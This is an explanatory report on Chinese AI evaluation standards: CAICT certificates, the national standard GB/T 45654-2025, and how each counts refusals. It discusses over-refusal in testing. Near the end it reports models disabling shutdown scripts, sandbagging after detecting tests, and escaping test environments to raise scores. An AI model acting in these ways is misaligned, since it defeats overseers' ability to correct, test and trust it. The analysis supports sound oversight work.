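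In a joint test with Ant Group, CAICT found that 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories. This matters if users can read the reasoning, since a filter on the final answer wouldn't catch sensitive content there. CAICT also reported that one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200% when testers tried to induce it. That figure is hard to interpret without the starting rate, since it could mean a rise from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%.

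The gaps partly reflect CAICT's priorities. In its November 2025 safety report, CAICT said that Chinese evaluations concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, whereas foreign ones focus more on frontier risks and malicious intentions. CAICT ranked loss of control over very advanced AI as a medium-to-low priority because it thought this was unlikely in the near term. AI Safety in China described it as surprising that the report did not discuss biological, chemical or nuclear risks, which CAICT's president had previously called important.

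The 2026 safety programme is broader again, with coding models, platforms for developing large models, smartphones and automated tests of agents. It also leads to certificates, as a conformity test does, so the line between benchmark and certification is less clear than it was in 2024. Unisound's July certificate for agent security fits the programme's timetable, though it may come from a separate round.

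A different safety benchmark, announced in July 2026, is easy to confuse with CAICT's. The National Industrial Information Security Development Research Center (国家工业信息安全发展研究中心) is building it and recruiting partners, according to 证券时报's *大模型安全测评基准共建行动正式启动* (2026). It covers six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and truthfulness. The announcement doesn't mention CAICT.

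### What a pass is worth

A pass is decent evidence that a product met one standard when CAICT tested it, but weaker evidence that the product is better than a rival without a certificate.

Companies seek evaluation largely to help sales, which is understandable, since few would volunteer for a test that brought them nothing. But they also choose which products to enter, presumably the ones they expect to pass, and the public doesn't hear about the rest. A certificate means much more if 5 out of 50 products passed than if all 50 did, in which case it may only show that the company applied. CAICT could address this problem by publishing the number of applicants and passes for each round, without naming anyone who failed.

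CAICT's closeness to the companies is a more serious concern, and it extends to the benchmarks. BAAI helped release Fangsheng and had a model in the first safety round. *Chinese SafetyQA* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presented a separate benchmark for factual knowledge about safety, and most of its team worked at Alibaba, with two members from CAICT. The best evidence against this concern is the coding evaluation. Nine of its 15 models were Alibaba's and only four models were rated below medium risk, so at least five of Alibaba's were medium or high risk. CAICT was evidently willing to publish bad news about a partner's products, though it mostly didn't say which model got which result.

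Because the scores are anonymous, a bank can't use them to choose between two chatbots, and a developer with a poor score faces little public pressure to improve. But naming the worst performers might drive companies away from a voluntary test, and regulators and researchers can still use anonymous results to see how the industry is doing. This defence is reasonable for models that companies submit themselves, but much weaker for open-source models, which CAICT can download and test without anyone's permission.

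On 19 November 2026 CAICT's AI institute warned that some organisations were using its name to sell assessments of AI data quality, which they presented as help with tasks such as getting approval to send data abroad or recording data as an asset in company accounts. According to 澎湃新闻, CAICT said that it had authorised nobody to provide such services, doesn't promise particular results and doesn't obtain qualifications for clients. The warning concerned datasets, so it isn't evidence that anyone has sold fake model certificates or that CAICT's own tests are unsound. But a customer who sees a "trustworthy AI" certificate should still confirm it with CAICT and ask which standard it covers.

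## How the standards relate to Chinese law and national standards

The standards from CAICT and AIIA are voluntary, so a company doesn't need a CAICT certificate to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. But it will probably have to register with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). This is required by the Interim Measures for generative AI services, binding rules that CAC issued in July 2023 with six other government bodies, including MIIT.

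China has no general AI law. The government prefers to add AI provisions to existing legislation, according to AI Safety in China, and one such revision to cyberspace legislation created no new binding duties for AI developers.

### Security assessment and filing

Article 17 of the Measures requires providers of services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" to carry out a security assessment and complete a filing. The quoted phrase roughly means services that can influence what the public thinks or does.

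CAICT's *Blue Paper Report on Large Model Governance (2023)* describes how filing worked in its first months. The provider enters details about itself, its algorithm and its product in an online system, and attaches a self-assessment of the algorithm's safety. If the submission passes review, the provider receives a filing number, which it must display on its website or app. Baidu, for example, filed its Wenxin algorithm and linked it to the chatbot Ernie Bot. By November 2023 CAC had issued numbers for 100 generative algorithms, 64 from service providers and 36 from companies that supply the technology behind a service.

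Rules from 2017 and 2018 required assessments of certain online services before today's chatbots existed. CAICT names content security as a core reason for these assessments, which helps explain why so much of the national standard for generative AI concerns what a model writes.

### The national standard behind filing

That standard is GB/T 45654-2025, which sets basic security requirements for generative AI services. It comes from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls China's most influential AI standards body. TC260 published a technical document, TC260-003, in February 2024. The committee then based the national standard on it, according to the translator's notes in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The final text came out on 25 April 2025 and took effect on 1 November.

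This GB/T standard is voluntary, but according to its introduction it supports filing, testing and evaluation. A provider doesn't break the law just by ignoring it, but would presumably have to convince the regulator in some other way that its service is safe. CSET doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

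- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", from inciting subversion to pornography
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five kinds of commercial wrongdoing, such as leaking trade secrets
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as their privacy
- two kinds of poor answer (inaccurate or unhelpful) in sensitive fields such as medicine and finance

It also covers training data and how the service is run. A provider must reject a data source if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or harmful, and must reassess the model after a major upgrade.

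No source shows that a CAICT certificate has any legal effect in filing, government procurement or a company's stock exchange listing. Third-party evaluators can use GB/T 45654-2025 as a reference, but the standard doesn't mention CAICT certificates or allow one to replace an assessment. CAICT is not among the 41 organisations that drafted it.

CAICT's own compliance guide also treats industry standards as voluntary commitments, separate from what a company must obey, such as laws, regulators' orders and mandatory standards. The guide, T/ISC 0080-2025, is an Internet Society of China standard on compliance management for general-purpose large models, and CAICT is its first-listed drafter. A buyer can still ask for a certificate in a tender or contract, but the obligation then comes from that tender or contract. A provider could also attach CAICT's results to its self-assessment, though the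 national standard gives them no special weight.

### How each test treats refusals

CAICT's safety score counts every refusal as safe. The national standard uses three separate banks of questions, which evaluators should update at least monthly.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample for the test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| General test of content | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 checked by software | At least 90% acceptable in each check |
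| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The main text of GB/T 45654-2025 requires the 90% threshold, while the two thresholds for refusals appear only in an annex of reference methods. As written, the main text is stricter than those two thresholds because it requires a model to refuse clearly extreme questions and questions that clearly try to elicit illegal content, and to answer all others.

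The model described earlier, which gives 700 good answers, 200 refusals and 100 bad answers to 1,000 questions, has a CAICT safety score of 90%. It would probably also get 90% in the national standard's content test, which is just enough to pass. An answer is acceptable in that test if it contains none of the 31 risks, and a refusal normally contains none. In fields such as medicine, however, an evaluator might mark a refusal down as unhelpful. On its own, the content test therefore has much the same weakness as CAICT's safety score.

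The third bank corrects this, because a model that refuses everything would pass the first two tests but fail the third, with 300 refusals where the standard allows 15. CAICT's responsibility score would also expose this model, but it has no pass mark and doesn't show whether the model refused a request for a bomb recipe or a harmless question about religion. The national standard makes this distinction by sorting the questions in advance, so it is the better test of excessive caution.

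The test could still miss a model that refuses every question on one topic. The must-not-refuse bank has to cover 13 topics, including China's political system, its history, gender and health, with at least 20 questions on each. Suppose an evaluator writes a bank of 500 questions, with only 20 on the political system and 20 on history. A model that refuses all the questions on the political system and nothing else has refused 4% of the bank, so it would probably pass. If it also refused all the history questions, it would reach 8% and probably fail.

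Test results also depend on who writes the questions. In 2023 CAICT complained of "swiping scores" (刷分), or gaming the tests, and of inconsistent results, with one model placing tenth in one ranking and very high in another. A provider that assesses itself with its own questions can inflate its model's scores even more easily. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun, an official at the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, describes a remedy that combines self-assessment with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. CAICT could act as one of those third parties, though the article doesn't name it.

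### Who handles content and who handles industry

Broadly, CAC and TC260 handle content and security, while MIIT and CAICT handle industrial development and product quality. For example, CAC can refuse a filing for a chatbot that produces banned content, while CAICT can tell a bank whether a platform has the functions it needs or whether a service answers quickly enough.

MIIT, CAC, the state planning agency and the state standards authority jointly issued guidelines for AI standards, dated June 2024, which CSET's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System for the National Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2025) translates. The guidelines set targets of more than 50 new national and industry standards by 2026 and over 1,000 companies taking part in promoting and applying standards. AIIA's documents don't count towards the 50 because they are neither national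 nor industry standards.

The guidelines divide AI standards into seven parts. Large models come under "key technologies", next to fields such as computer vision, while safety and governance are a separate part. For large models, the guidelines list four subjects: general technical requirements, evaluation metrics and methods, the maturity of services, and evaluation of generated content. The three published parts of the GB/T 45288-2025 series match the first three almost exactly. Two more parts, on vision models and multimodal models, are planned.

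GB/T 45288-2025 therefore belongs on the quality side, but it isn't CAICT's work. A different committee, TC28 on information technology, is responsible for SAC's *人工智能 大模型 第2部分* (2025), the part on evaluation. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) heads its list of drafters, and CAICT is not on the list. The tests cover skills such as translation, mathematical reasoning and image recognition, with at least 200 items per skill and results averaged over three runs. The series competes directly with the capability tests in CAICT's system, so a company could reasonably question whether it needs both.

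SAC takes yet another approach to refusals. Human raters score each answer from one to five on several qualities. A model gets full marks for harmlessness if it strictly refuses every potentially harmful question, but raters also judge whether answers are useful and complete, so a needless refusal should lose points on those qualities.

The two sides partly overlap. CESI is also the lead drafter of GB/T 45654-2025, and MIIT helped issue the Interim Measures. The planned scope of MIIT's own AI standards committee includes safety governance, data security and ethics, as well as large models and computing hardware. If the committee works in all these areas, its work will overlap with TC260's.

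### From voluntary to official standards

CAICT's best route to official standards is through that committee, because the plan gives CAICT the secretariat. Under the plan, the committee is to focus its early work on large models, and to work with industry alliances and local governments to train companies in the standards and get them to comply. AIIA is the obvious alliance for this, though the plan doesn't name it.

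In August 2026 MIIT approved a series of CAICT-led industry standards on large model platforms (Notice No. 18 of 2026). According to the business news outlet Yicai, the series covers data processing, model training, inference (running a trained model), and the scheduling and maintenance of computing resources. Four of the standards were due to take effect on 1 November 2026. Yicai, which relied on CAICT for its account, describes them as an authoritative basis for building and choosing platforms.

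None of these standards is documented as being based on an earlier AIIA standard. AIIA/PG 0141-2024 covers similar subjects, including the preparation of data on AI development platforms, so CAICT may well have reused material from it, though the similar subjects and shared author don't prove this. Comparing the clauses would settle the question, as would a note from MIIT on the drafting history.

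The compliance guide is evidently the one CAICT sought co-drafters for in July 2024. The Internet Society published it a year later, and it took effect on 18 August 2025. In this case, the voluntary document draws on official ones. T/ISC 0080-2025 turns existing rules into a checklist of 49 obligations, including security assessment and filing. For the question banks, it refers readers to TC260-003, although the national standard based on that document had come out almost three months before the guide. It cites no AIIA text.

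The guide is also looser than the national standard in one place. Under GB/T 45654-2025, if a spot check of ordinary labelled training data finds any illegal or harmful content, the provider must discard the whole batch. The guide requires this only when such content exceeds 5%, so a company could follow the guide and still fall short of the national standard. The drafters may have confused this rule with the 5% limit for data sources.

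TC260-003 is the clearest case of guidance becoming an official standard. It became GB/T 45654-2025 after 14 months, through a process run by TC260, and the listed drafters include neither CAICT nor AIIA. The only documented uptake of AIIA's texts is in another voluntary standard, T/ISC 0076-2025, which cites them.

### Severe risks

In December 2024 AIIA released safety commitments signed by 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* says they closely mirror the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the Seoul summit earlier that year, in which developers promised to decide in advance which severe risks they would treat as intolerable. A second version of the Chinese commitments, in the summer of 2025, put slightly more emphasis on preventing risks from the most advanced models, but DeepSeek did not sign it. AI Frontiers also reports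 that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. Because of that record, the Chinese commitments are weak evidence of what companies do in practice.

TC260 has gone further in describing the dangers. It released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September under CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework calls for shared principles on catastrophic risks and for AI to remain under human control. It also warns that self-improving AI could develop faster than people can predict or manage.

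Some of its examples come from reported behaviour. Models have changed or disabled a shutdown script to finish a task. Others have deliberately performed worse after detecting a test, or broken out of a test environment into real outside systems to raise their scores. TC260 also lists the risk that an agent with a legitimate task will launch an unrequested cyberattack.

Every kind of certificate depends on the product behaving in the conformity test as it will in use. If a model can recognise a test and hide what it can do, a good result may be weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards.

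The framework is not law. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compared the first version to a governance "toolbox", and the third version still classifies risks and suggests responses.

The trustworthy large model standards seem to have adopted little of this. The 2022 edition of AIIA/PG 0074 Part 4 predates both the commitments and the framework. T/ISC 0080-2025 lists an earlier version of the framework in its bibliography, but none of its 49 obligations concerns loss of control or dangerous capabilities. CAICT's closest work is its tests of whether coding models help with cyberattacks and its guide to agent security.

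The national standard has a similar gap. It lists 31 risks, including promoting terrorism, but leaves out giving practical help with a biological weapon and escaping human control. A chatbot could therefore pass the national standard's tests and earn a CAICT certificate without anyone measuring either of these risks.

### A testing ground or industrial promotion

In 2023, CAICT saw the voluntary standards as a way for China to try out requirements before making them official. China had no dedicated standard for assessing large models at the time, and CAICT's blue paper described AIIA's evaluation method for them, evidently the 0074 series, as a way to explore specific regulatory requirements for controllability and trustworthiness. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance, a separate body, made a similar argument when he told CNR that industry groups can bring users and security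 companies together to write association standards, and even industry and national ones.

Such experiments are also needed. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, told CNR that China still lacks routine professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of a model's guardrails. CAICT's January 2026 report on AI safety governance likewise describes defences against AI risks as still exploratory and testing as increasingly difficult. A voluntary programme can try a new method and drop it if it doesn't work, which is much harder once companies have a legal duty to comply.

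The standards can be useful to buyers, even if a sceptic would say they mainly promote the industry. A hospital that buys a large model platform benefits from a common list of functions to check, even one partly meant to help sell platforms. In support of the sceptical view, companies choose whether to take part, successful ones advertise their certificates, and nobody faces a penalty for ignoring the standards. The joint guidelines of 2024 also present standards largely as a way to support the industry's growth.

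Both views can be right about different subjects. The testing-ground view is plausible for platforms and tools, where CAICT writes both voluntary standards and the industry standards that MIIT approves. It is much weaker for safety, where the regulator has used TC260's documents as its testing ground and CAICT's compliance guide has borrowed from them. That could change if the MIIT committee turned Part 4 of the 0074 series into an industry standard, which would also make Part 4's requirements much easier for outsiders to examine.
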